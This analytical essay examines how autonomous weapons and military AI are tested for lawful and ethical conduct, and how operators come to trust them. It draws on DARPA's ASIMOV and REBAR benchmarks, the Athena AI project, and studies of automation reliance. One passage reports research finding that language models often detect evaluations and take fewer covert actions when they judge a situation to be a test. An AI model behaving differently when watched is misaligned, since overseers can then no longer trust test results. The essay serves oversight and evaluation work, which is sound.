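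To bring wrong flags down to one in 20, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.1 per cent of the other objects, a twentyfold improvement. A careful operator could also catch some of the wrong flags. If the operator rejects 90 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the right ones, about 18 lawful targets and 2 other objects remain, so one strike in ten is still wrongful. Human-machine testing can measure whether operators reject 90 per cent of wrong flags under fire.

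Ethical test criteria therefore have to count separately each kind of error that matters. Mistaking a burnt-out tank for a target wastes a missile, but mistaking a school bus for one may kill children, so a report should give an error rate for each type of protected person or object. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a related point when it criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability at distinction as one simple measure.

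Lawmakers can make the same mistake. A US Senate bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require the armed forces to use appropriate human judgement, monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently and "take deliberate steps to ensure accuracy". If officials took accuracy to mean the share of correct labels, the classifier above would look excellent.

### Proportionality and precautions

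Proportionality is much harder to test than distinction. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a drone that finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it is permitted to attack. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south.

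Nobody can judge the drone's decision right or wrong from the picture alone. Stopping the convoy brings a large military advantage if it is carrying rockets that will hit a city within the hour, but a small one if it is carrying field kitchens, and the trucks may look the same from above. The right decision also depends on the wider plan and on what the commander knew at the time. Even with all that information, civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and experienced officers may disagree.

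Poor definitions can also make a test unreliable. Arkin and colleagues summarise proportionality as using no more force than the military objective requires. A small bomb could meet that standard and still kill too many civilians for a trivial gain, so a test built on the summary could pass an unlawful attack.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, acknowledge that proportionality is hard to quantify. They assume that people have found acceptable measures for some ethical attributes, and leave the rest to the commander. They ask how to combine these measures when software simulates far more options than people could review. Their method sets the weights statistically, giving more weight to attributes that help distinguish between the simulated courses of action.

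Akay and colleagues write that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then vary little. This makes sense for ranking options but not for deciding whether any of them is acceptable. If every option would kill many civilians, the commander especially needs to know that, because the right choice may be to do nothing.

Their first formula also seems to work against their stated aim, which is to avoid giving an attribute a high weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. As printed, the formula makes the weight proportional to the entropy of those variances, and entropy is highest when they are equal. If there are two courses of action and the risk to troops has a variance of 0.04 in both, its entropy is 1. If civilian harm has variances of 0.09 and 0.01, its entropy is 0.47. The formula then gives risk to troops 68 per cent of the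 weight and civilian harm 32 per cent, although only civilian harm differs in variance between the two.

Testers can still check parts of a proportionality judgement. They can compare the number of people the software predicts will be in the blast area with the number who were there. A commander can also set a limit in advance, such as that the drone must not mark a target with more than two civilians within 50 metres. Compliance with this limit is easy to score, but it doesn't show that a strike is proportionate, because the limit ignores the target's military value. It would forbid a strike that kills three civilians but saves a city, and allow one that kills two civilians to destroy a field kitchen.

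The duty to take precautions is hard to test for a different reason: it covers the care an attacker takes as well as the result. Attackers must do everything feasible to check a target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A drone that strikes the right vehicle after one hasty look gets the same result as one that first looked from three sides. What counts as feasible depends on how much time and fuel were left and what other weapons were available.

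Testers can observe some precautions in the drone's behaviour. They can drive a bus into the blast area after the operator has confirmed a strike and time how long the drone takes to abort. They can also check whether it takes a second look when it has time, or moves to a safer angle. Arkin and colleagues go beyond the legal minimum with Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce harm to civilians and to accept some disadvantage to themselves. A test of that principle would have to give the drone a way to spare people that sets back its mission, such as waiting ten minutes while the convoy passes the hospital.

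*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that a system can be less reliable at striking and yet more ethical, if it strikes less often because of features that limit collateral damage. A drone that waits to avoid such damage, for example, will miss some targets, so a single success rate would make it look worse than a less careful design. Test reports should therefore separate strikes that the drone withheld to limit collateral damage from those it failed to carry out.

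### Legal review alongside testing

States already have a procedure for checking whether a weapon can comply with the law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Arkin and colleagues count 174 states that have ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

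Lawyers traditionally begin this review after the technical tests and use the results as evidence. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) observe that reviews typically come late in the purchasing process, which leaves little room to change the design. Davidovic and Regan want the review to run alongside TEVV instead. They draw on the legal scholars Vestner and Rossi, who suggested that engineers may need to write legal requirements into the technical specifications of AI-enabled weapons.

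A lawyer who reviews a rifle can leave it to the soldier to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. When software picks out the targets or strongly influences the choice, whether the weapon can be used lawfully depends on its error rates, which the lawyer can learn only from tests. Testers in turn need lawyers to say what counts as a violation and which protected people and objects the scenarios must include.

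Suppose the lawyers ask whether the imagined drone recognises surrender, and testers find that it does from 100 metres but not from 400. The lawyers could approve it on condition that operators bring it within 100 metres before confirming a strike, and the testers would then check whether crews under pressure do so. If the legal review came last, the army might already have bought hundreds of drones with cameras too weak for the job. Davidovic and Regan add that when changed circumstances require new tests, they may also require a new legal review.

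A lawyer who has spent two years helping to shape a weapon may find it hard to reject, so someone from outside the project should give the final approval. The legal review establishes only whether the weapon has lawful uses, and a commander still has to judge each attack.

The law is also only a minimum. Arkin and colleagues give the example of a soldier under attack from child soldiers. The soldier may have a legal right to shoot, but should still ask whether there is another way out. Legal reviewers have no reason to fail a weapon that always shoots in that situation. If an army wants a higher standard, its commanders have to write it into the test criteria.

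### Athena AI in Australia

Australia tried to involve lawyers and ethicists early in the development of Athena AI, software that helps soldiers identify people and objects they are not allowed to attack. It alerts the operator when it detects non-combatants, protected symbols, or signs of surrender or injury. Roberson and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes the software, describe how the team did this from 2018.

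A former military legal officer wrote scenarios that required difficult decisions with limited intelligence, and academics, defence scientists and industry reviewed them. The scenarios shaped the user interface and the software's rules. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human performance then worked out how code could support the law of war, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months in light of the neural networks' performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. It also keeps a table of ethical risks that names the person responsible for dealing with each one and sets a date.

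Engineers can trace every network to its training data and its results on footage not used in training. Operators can see the system's confidence and its estimates of blast damage. The project also made "improved ethical decision making" one of its core measures of technical performance, which is ambitious because it requires a way to measure that improvement.

Roberson and colleagues do not report any such measurement, or how often the software recognises a surrender. In 2022 the system was going through TEVV, which included an independent study of how people perform with it. The case is good evidence that a small company can build legal and ethical requirements into a product from the start, but it is not evidence that soldiers who use the product make fewer unlawful attacks.

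The independent study matters because a warning system can make people less careful. Suppose an operator working alone notices 80 per cent of surrenders, and the software detects 70 per cent. If the operator keeps looking as carefully as before and the two make mistakes independently, together they catch 94 per cent. If the operator starts to treat the absence of an alert as permission to fire, they catch only the 70 per cent that the software detects, fewer than the operator would catch alone. A test of the software alone would give the same result in both cases.

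### DARPA's attempt to score ethics

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to produce the figures that Athena's case lacks. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), set out a 24-month programme to develop benchmarks for autonomous weapons, but not the weapons themselves. Contractors would break down each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into "observables" that a computer can read from a simulated mission, such as whether the weapon obeyed a no-strike list.

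The weapon's software would need "test ports" where testers can read its intermediate steps as well as its final decision. DARPA also suggested that testers might one day sort the weapon's decisions into ethical true and false positives and negatives, as they already do with a classifier's labels.

Some of the principles are hard to test this way because they concern the developers more than the weapon. In DARPA's example, "equitable" means that developers took deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A simulated flight cannot show whether they did so, but project records might.

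By the end of the first phase, DARPA wants a benchmark to be able to evaluate 80 per cent of cases and return the correct ethical level in 68 per cent of trials. Both figures should reach 95 per cent in the second phase. But measuring how often the benchmark is correct requires someone to know the correct level first. DARPA's worked example counts how many similar scenes get the same score, so a benchmark that gave every weapon the top score would pass perfectly. An advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions is meant to provide the human judgement.

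In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

### A drone that saw bystanders and marked targets anyway

The most informative results come from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded benchmark. REBAR very probably came out of the ASIMOV programme, because Kitware and the simulation company Duality both worked on REBAR, and Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV.

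Diller and colleagues broke the five principles down into 43 attributes, then into 121 values, actions and behaviours, and finally into 135 observables. They tested a simulated quadcopter that searched an area for military equipment such as a mobile radar. Across 215 versions of the mission, they varied the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were nearby, and how close they were.

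The drone did well at recognising civilians, enemy vehicles and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easiest scenes. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

This drone would have passed a test of recognition and mission success. The result strongly supports testing ethical behaviour directly, because recognising a civilian and taking one into account are separate abilities. An engineer could have predicted the failure from the design, since the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target cover the confidence and consistency of the drone's labels and the number of angles from which it has viewed the target, but not bystanders. A benchmark would still have to catch this failure to be useful.

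REBAR's score can mislead a commander who sees it without the confidence figure, because it can rise when a drone fails an observable. Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100. A drone's score on each run is the lowest difficulty among the observables it passed, and its confidence is the share of observables it passed. In Diller and colleagues' example, a drone that passes three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50 scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. On the next run, it fails the observable with a difficulty of 30, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67 per cent.

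The confidence figure has its own weakness because it gives every observable equal weight. If the system failed "do not mark targets near civilians" but passed two observables about finding vehicles, the commander would still see 67 per cent. Accuracy has the same problem, except that it counts objects instead of principles. Diller and colleagues avoid this in their results by reporting the bystander behaviour separately.

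Whether the difficulty scale measures ethical difficulty is also debatable. In the vehicle recognition example, difficulty rises with rain, fog, altitude and time from midday. These conditions make a scene harder to see, but they don't make it harder to judge ethically. For example, a convoy beside a hospital may be very hard to judge even on a sunny day.

Arkin and colleagues, two of whom work for Lockheed Martin, designed a two-part score, also with DARPA funding. A number rates legal compliance: 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. A letter can follow for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as A for double intention. Keeping the two apart is sensible, since honourable conduct in one respect shouldn't make up for an illegal attack. Arkin and colleagues have not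 yet published scores for a weapon.

All these benchmarks score the weapon, but operators also need an accurate idea of its ethical conduct, and very little research addresses that. The title of a 2023 work by Weltman, Kohn and others, *Calibration of ethical trust for lethal autonomous weapons systems*, describes this missing research, but Mezzacappa and colleagues only cite the work among publications on trust, without describing its method or results. If researchers asked operators to estimate how often the REBAR drone marks targets near civilians, those who had only seen how well it recognises civilians would probably guess far too low.

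### Will good conduct carry over to new scenes?

A drone that passes every test scenario may still fail in one that testers did not include. Adding scenarios helps, but testers can also learn something about untested scenarios by finding out what the drone's good behaviour depends on.

One way is to change a single feature at a time. The two versions of the drone described earlier had identical test records, though one relied on the red cross emblem and the other on pale paint. Testers could show each version a pale ambulance, a grey ambulance with the same emblem and a pale truck without one. The first version would spare both ambulances regardless of their paint, while the second would mark the grey one. These three pictures would reveal a difference that did not appear in 50 ordinary sightings, but only if someone thought to vary the paint.

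Testers can also find out which part of the system causes a violation. REBAR's designers can replace the drone's image recognition with perfect information about every object in the scene. If the drone then stops marking targets near bystanders, poor image recognition caused the violation, and the problem may be rare in clear weather. If it continues, the fault is in its decision rules and will persist in all conditions. Engineers would fix a recognition problem with more training images and a decision problem with a new rule.

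General-purpose language models, which armed forces are bringing into planning, are harder to test than simple object recognisers because they may detect that they are being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell evaluations from ordinary use. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning identified the situation as a test. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that it was increasingly common for models to be able to distinguish tests from real use.

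This weakens any attempt to judge a model's character from its answers to known questions. *The Character, Competence, & Control of Large Language Models* (Perry, 2026) proposes that commanders assess language models much as they assess junior lieutenants. It compares models for military decision support using scores from a public set of tests, and finds large differences in ethical alignment, reliability and robustness. Such scores can rule out a model that behaves badly even in a test, but they are weaker grounds for confidence in one that behaves well, because it may behave differently outside the test. Shadow testing on real staff work gives better evidence because the test is harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

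### Whose values, and against whom?

Every pass criterion in these tests reflects somebody's values. DARPA's programme uses "military operational values", which it defines as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel in operations, and it treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of them. Armies need weapons that do what commanders want, but civilians near the target would be unlikely to choose this as a measure of ethics, and a commander's intent can be unlawful. REBAR lets users adjust how conditions affect difficulty, so two armies could test the same drone in the same scenes and get different scores.

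Tests can be useful even when people disagree about ethics. Nearly all states accept that soldiers may not attack the wounded or people who have surrendered, and testing whether a weapon follows those rules requires little moral theory. People disagree far more about how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians, or how to weigh a future attack against a certain death now. Combining results on such questions into one score hides the disagreement in the choice of weights. Testers can instead report what the weapon does, for example how many civilians were near the targets it marked, and leave the judgement to people who are accountable for it.

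*Trusting technology to wage war* argues that a focus on trustworthy machines sidelines the question of whom armed forces use them against. This objection builds on the work of Maja Zehfuss, who holds that talk of ethics was supposed to restrain war but has helped to legitimise it and even make it more violent. The article finds an assumption in American, British and Australian defence documents that "we" will build ethical machines and use them virtuously while adversaries will not. It cites Kate Devitt, who worked on Athena AI and said that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie".

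The classifier example shows how a test can hide the question of whom a weapon is used against. Someone had to label 20 of the 1,000 objects as lawful targets. If a state labels every man of military age in a district as a combatant, a classifier that flags all of them will pass a test of distinction with a perfect score. The testers would be measuring how closely the software follows the state's definition, even though the definition itself is wrong. Legal reviewers could object, but they usually work for the same state.

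The critique is persuasive about how people use the language of ethics, but less persuasive as a reason to stop testing. An army that abandoned ethical tests would not debate its wars more honestly, and would probably kill more people by mistake. Testers can make the political choice easier to see by stating in their reports who the intended targets are, who labelled the examples and what definition they used, so that a parliament or a court can challenge those decisions.

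In their database, Conn and colleagues would raise some of these questions before anyone builds the weapon. For the weapon that recognises faces, they ask why anyone should design and use such a system at all, and whether there is a need to target people instead of facilities. They note that the same drone might help to find a terrorist or help a dictator to terrorise citizens, but testers would record the same error rates for both uses.

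## How do test results become trust in the field?

Test results can change trust only if they reach the people who decide. A case study in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an operator who has to decide without them. She is flying an attack drone towards enemy troop carriers, and this is her third time in the field with a drone that can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the link. She can steer by hand and risk losing the signal, or switch on the autonomous mode, although the carriers are moving fast and throwing up dust that may confuse the software. Testers could have measured how often the drone loses a target in dust, but she has no such figure. She chooses the autonomous mode after hearing that a colleague's drone lost its link during a manual attack. Her attack succeeds, but her success and her colleague's lost link are not much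 evidence of how the drone copes with dust.

### What the commander and the operator need to know

The commander needs to know the weapon's operating envelope, the risk that remains inside it, how the alternatives perform and whether the planned use is lawful. For the imagined drone, a one-page summary could combine the results described earlier with a comparison:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Envelope | Open farmland in full daylight, current software. No tests in towns at dusk |
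| Remaining risk | Farmland at midday: 0 of 300 ambulances marked, so the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent. Edge of a town: 3 of 60, so up to 12 per cent |
| Crew's check | 20 of 20 operators stopped a wrong mark when they had 30 seconds to look. Up to 14 per cent of similar operators might not |
| Alternatives | Crews without the recogniser marked 2 of 300 ambulances and found 80 per cent of armoured vehicles, against 95 per cent with it |
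| Legal status | Lawful if operators bring the drone within 100 metres before confirming, so that it can recognise surrender |
| Expiry | The next software update or the first snow |

From this comparison, the commander can expect the drone to find more targets. She can't conclude that it is safer for ambulances, because a difference of two marked ambulances against none could easily be luck.

Operators have to decide whether to accept, check or refuse each mark. Razin and Alexander write that operators need to understand what a system is for and when they can expect it to work, but have less need to know exactly how it works. Their page could be a card:

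| Decision | When |
|---|---|
| Accept after one look | Open field, daylight, whole vehicle in view, drone within 100 metres |
| Check from a second angle | Buildings nearby, vehicle partly hidden, or a shape like a covered hay bale |
| Refuse | Dusk, a protective emblem, a crew climbing out with raised hands, or a box that trails behind its vehicle |

The back of the card could show the three ambulances that the drone wrongly marked. It should also show whether the drone looks for the same target again or chooses another if it loses its target after the link fails. This question comes from the European case study.

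Testers should test the card too. They can give it to half the operators in an exercise and compare the two groups' reliance rates. Operators may treat any situation missing from the card as safe, so it should tell them to refuse a mark in conditions it doesn't cover. In the Increment interview, Danks said one question developers should be asking is how to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't.

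### Displays of the system's confidence

A printed card can't cover every case on the screen, so designers have tried showing how confident the system is each time. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots who used an automated aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Some saw only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a graph of its changing confidence. Those who saw the graph made more accurate decisions, according to a summary in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*. But they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

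Doing the opposite of low-confidence advice can be worse than following it. If an operator must choose between two options and the advice is right 60 per cent of the time, always doing the opposite will make him right only 40 per cent of the time. Low confidence should instead prompt him to check the situation himself.

Newer experiments found less benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions, with a recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When its confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and their decisions did not improve overall.

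Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from adding confidence estimates to an aid for avoiding collisions between ships. McGuirl and Sarter's participants were pilots who saw a graph instead of a label. Either difference might explain their better results, but nobody has tested the two separately.

A confidence display also has to be accurate. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, concludes that people tend to over-rely on a system or lose trust in it when its stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. The studies it covers on this point all used simulated AI. Testers would have to check the drone's confidence figure in each condition, as they check the labels, before putting it on the screen. Outside the envelope, nobody knows whether the figure falls when accuracy does, so a simple light sensor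 may warn of dusk better than the model's confidence.

Constant cues can also add to an operator's workload. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an alternative in which the system gives a cue only when it detects over-trust or under-trust. This improved team performance in an earlier experiment. On a battlefield, however, the software would need good estimates of its own accuracy and the operator's in the current scene, but it lacks those estimates when conditions change.

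### When explanations make reliance worse

Explaining a system's advice sometimes helps people judge it, as engineers often hope. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, students made faster and more accurate decisions when they could see how the recommender had weighed each vehicle's fuel use, speed and visibility, and what it predicted would happen. They also trusted the recommender more.

Two earlier experiments by members of the same team show a possible drawback of transparency. More transparency helped participants tell right advice from wrong, but it also made them more inclined to agree, and most of the improvement came from accepting right advice. In a study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the team cites, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right and wrong advice apart.

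Operators of a weapon can make more correct decisions and still do more harm. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 75 are right. Without explanations, operators accept 60 of the right ones and reject 15 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 70 and reject 13. Their correct decisions rise from 75 to 83 and missed targets fall from 15 to 5, but wrongful strikes rise from 10 to 12. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, the loss rises from 115 to 125.

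Razin and Alexander offer one reason why this happens. Research suggests that users decide whether to trust a system's advice from a general impression of the system, rather than by examining each explanation critically, as designers often assume. The mere appearance of openness can then reassure them. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants with more information reported higher trust, but made better decisions only if the system also gave them a recommendation.

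Razin and Alexander reject the idea that transparency should always increase trust. An honest explanation of a bad system should reduce it.

Explaining a system before the mission may be safer than adding explanations during it. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand which factors the collision aid considered. They followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier study. Those participants had followed it 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. The comparison is weak because the aid had also changed and now took account of the navigation rules the students had learned.

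Still, briefing operators beforehand takes little effort, and some facts are more useful before launch than on a screen later. An operator who knows that his version of the imagined drone relies on pale paint can expect trouble with ambulances in winter. The briefing therefore supports values-based trust as well as prediction.

### Training that includes failures

*Remotely seeing is believing* follows the researcher Muir in treating calibration as a gradual process in which people repeatedly watch how a system behaves. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, similarly considers simulations and exercises key to operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, the semi-autonomous jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

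Operators seldom see rare failures in ordinary practice. If the drone makes a certain mistake once in 100 sightings, an operator has about a 60 per cent chance of not seeing it in 50 sightings. Trainers therefore have to plant failures. Operators who see ten failures in one day may decide that the drone is useless, so trainers should also tell them the measured failure rate. The first session should include some failures, because first impressions seemed to last in Scielzo and Lin's flight simulator even after the quality of the advice changed.

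An armed force can also require operators to pass an examination based on the test findings. Examiners would mix wrong marks with correct ones and set a minimum for both reliance rates. By the formula testers use for the drone, an operator who stops all ten wrong marks might still let through 26 per cent of similar ones. To show that this error rate is below 10 per cent, the operator would have to stop 29 wrong marks in a row. The operator's certificate should specify the software version and the conditions, since an update can bring new mistakes.

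General courses can't replace this. In *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, Stassis (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND proposes courses leading to "stackable" certificates that build AI skills over time. These courses can teach an officer what an error rate is, but not that a specific drone mistakes covered hay bales for trucks.

Examiners should also test whether operators can identify targets without the recogniser, because people who rarely practise a skill may lose it. Some American lawmakers share this worry. A Senate draft of the 2026 defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

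### Roff and Danks's three routes to deeper trust

Training of this kind mainly builds trust in what the weapon will do. In their slides, Roff and Danks list three possible changes for building the deeper trust they had in mind, and suggest that an armed force might need all three.

Their first proposal is a specialist handler, like the soldier who works with a military dog. Search (2026), the first US Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, makes the same comparison in *A Rulebook for Surprises*. He writes that handing control to the aircraft's software turned him from a pilot into something like a dog handler. On the software's first live flight in such an aircraft, it only had to hold a set height and speed inside an area on the map, but it made an inappropriate turn. He ordered it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

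Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. It would rate tasks by their difficulty for the software, which may differ greatly from their difficulty for a person. For example, a pilot may easily adapt when a patrol area changes from a rectangle to another shape, while the software may handle it badly. Simulators would supply a "heatmap" of the software's reliability at each task. The manual would also rate a task as harder when the operator has little attention to spare, as when a fighter pilot can send the software a command only once every five minutes. This is a practical way to give operators test results, though, as Search recognises, the heatmap will mislead them if the simulator's sensor data are cleaner than those in combat.

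He also wants operators to judge surprising behaviour on its merits instead of treating it as a fault. That makes sense for movement, and he expects people to keep control of choosing targets and firing. It would be a bad rule for targeting, where operators have reason to stop if the system unexpectedly marks an unfamiliar vehicle as a target.

A handler can build well-calibrated trust in a drone based on its predictability, and perhaps on some sense of why it acts as it does. But unlike a dog, a drone gets software updates, which can change the behavior its handler has learned to predict. The rest of the unit may also end up trusting the handler rather than the drone, and lose its basis for relying on the drone if he is wounded.

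The second proposal is to train the weapon with the whole unit, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. More people then see what it does, and nobody depends on one specialist. But because the stakes are low, a unit may spend months with a drone that finds empty vehicles perfectly and never see how it responds to a surrendering crew. Familiarity could then make soldiers confident in its ethical conduct without evidence. Trainers can reduce this risk by staging surrenders and sending ambulances through the exercise.

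Finally, Roff and Danks proposed changing how armed forces develop and buy these weapons so that everyone understands the systems and their uses. This is the most promising route to values-based trust. Operators who helped decide how many missed tanks to accept to spare one ambulance know what the designers put first. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations written with 49 specialists, supports several parts of this approach, calling for early limits on a system's use, constant communication between people at different stages of its life, and continuous training for developers and testers as well as users. These recommendations are the participants' judgements, and the project does not measure their effect on trust. Soldiers also change posts, and they will take this knowledge with them unless someone writes it down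 and teaches it to their replacements.

At best, the three routes give people accurate beliefs about what a weapon's conduct depends on and about the people who built it.

### Widening autonomy in steps

An armed force can also field a weapon gradually. The drone might first only suggest targets, then strike targets that an operator confirms, and eventually choose targets itself within a small area. At each step a few units would use it before the rest. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks similarly recommends putting military AI agents under commanders, qualifying them on real missions and building trust by observing their performance, while commanders own the risk.

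Expanding a weapon's autonomy in steps can produce good evidence about predictability, because the evidence comes from real operations. But success at one step is only weak evidence about the next. Suppose a drone marks 1,000 objects while operators are confirming strikes. It marks 50 of them wrongly, the operators stop 48 of those attacks, and the official record contains two wrongful strikes. If the army removes the confirmation step because of that record, it should expect 50 wrongful strikes per 1,000 marks, or 25 times as many. The army must therefore base its decision on everything the drone marked, including the marks that operators rejected.

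Commanders will also tend to try a new weapon first where it is likely to work, which makes its record look better than it would elsewhere. Real missions expose civilians to its mistakes, so laboratory and field tests should come first. The plan needs a rule for when to take autonomy away, for example after an update or after two wrong marks in a week. The army should set that rule before anyone has a stake in the outcome.

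### Who gains from high trust?

Developers have an interest in high trust. At an Air Force conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, urged the service to build trust in AI for defence against drones. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports that Hiatt wants people to start inside the decision loop and end up outside it. Operators may have only seconds to react to a mass attack, which is a good argument for automation. But Hiatt also described directed-energy weapons as "physics fact". Physics can show that a beam will disable a drone, but separate tests are needed to show whether the software aims it at the right aircraft.

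Senior officers sometimes describe the goal as high trust. In the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey spoke of creating "high trust human machine teams". Such trust is a good goal only if the machines' performance justifies it. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), published by Defense One on 20 September, reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. All three could help calibrate trust, but comfort is a poor measure of success because the Patriot crews of 2003 were also comfortable with their system.

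The pressure to adopt AI also comes from senior leaders. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and listed targeting among the uses of AI (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). An officer who reports that a weapon isn't ready may then look like an obstacle. Roff told the Carnegie Council that incentives and organisational culture strongly influence whether people use a technology as its designers expected. But Danks said that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon in a Western military has good reason to be careful, because they answer for its failures. This incentive works only if investigators find the failures and trace them to a decision.

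### Time pressure and the September 2026 hearing

Suppose a targeting staff has 1,000 minutes a day to check proposed targets. With 50 proposals, it can spend 20 minutes on each. If software raises the number of proposals to 1,000, the staff has one minute for each, although a person still approves every strike.

People rely more on automation when they are short of time, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. This reliance may have been justified, since participants' accuracy, averaged over the whole experiment, rose from about 65 per cent in their initial answers to 79 per cent in their final ones. But people also follow worthless advice. In two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified enemies and civilian allies and then heard a robot's random opinion, which reduced their accuracy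 by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so people may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire. These were simulations, and an army would be unlikely to field a system that guesses at random.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An undated notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, is probably for the same hearing. It lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but no serving official or company representative.

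Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American war against Iran, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sift data and that the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes his assurance that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because a person can make every final decision and still have too little time or information to notice a mistake.

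AI's role in the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, is much less clear. Common Dreams reported in March 2026 that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces bombed the school, killing at least 175 people. Lawmakers asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked, but their questions are not evidence that AI did so. Ansari (2026), a member of the House, proposed an amendment in June that would have required a report on how the military used AI in its strikes on Iran.

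Besides asking for information, Human Rights Watch (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put rules and guarantees in place. The case for a pause is strongest where nobody has measured how well people catch the software's mistakes. It is weaker for a system that testers have compared with unaided crews and found to cause fewer wrongful strikes, since stopping its use could lead to more civilian deaths.

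Existing tests rarely supply that measurement. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use the models under time pressure and in a hierarchy. A junior officer may hesitate to reject a target that a general has already seen on the same screen. Testers who plant mistakes in an exercise should therefore run it at the speed of a real campaign and with the usual chain of command.

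The time available for checking is therefore part of the operating envelope. If the imagined drone's commander gives her operators three seconds to check instead of the 30 they had in the test, their perfect record no longer applies, even if the drone flies over the same fields in the same light.
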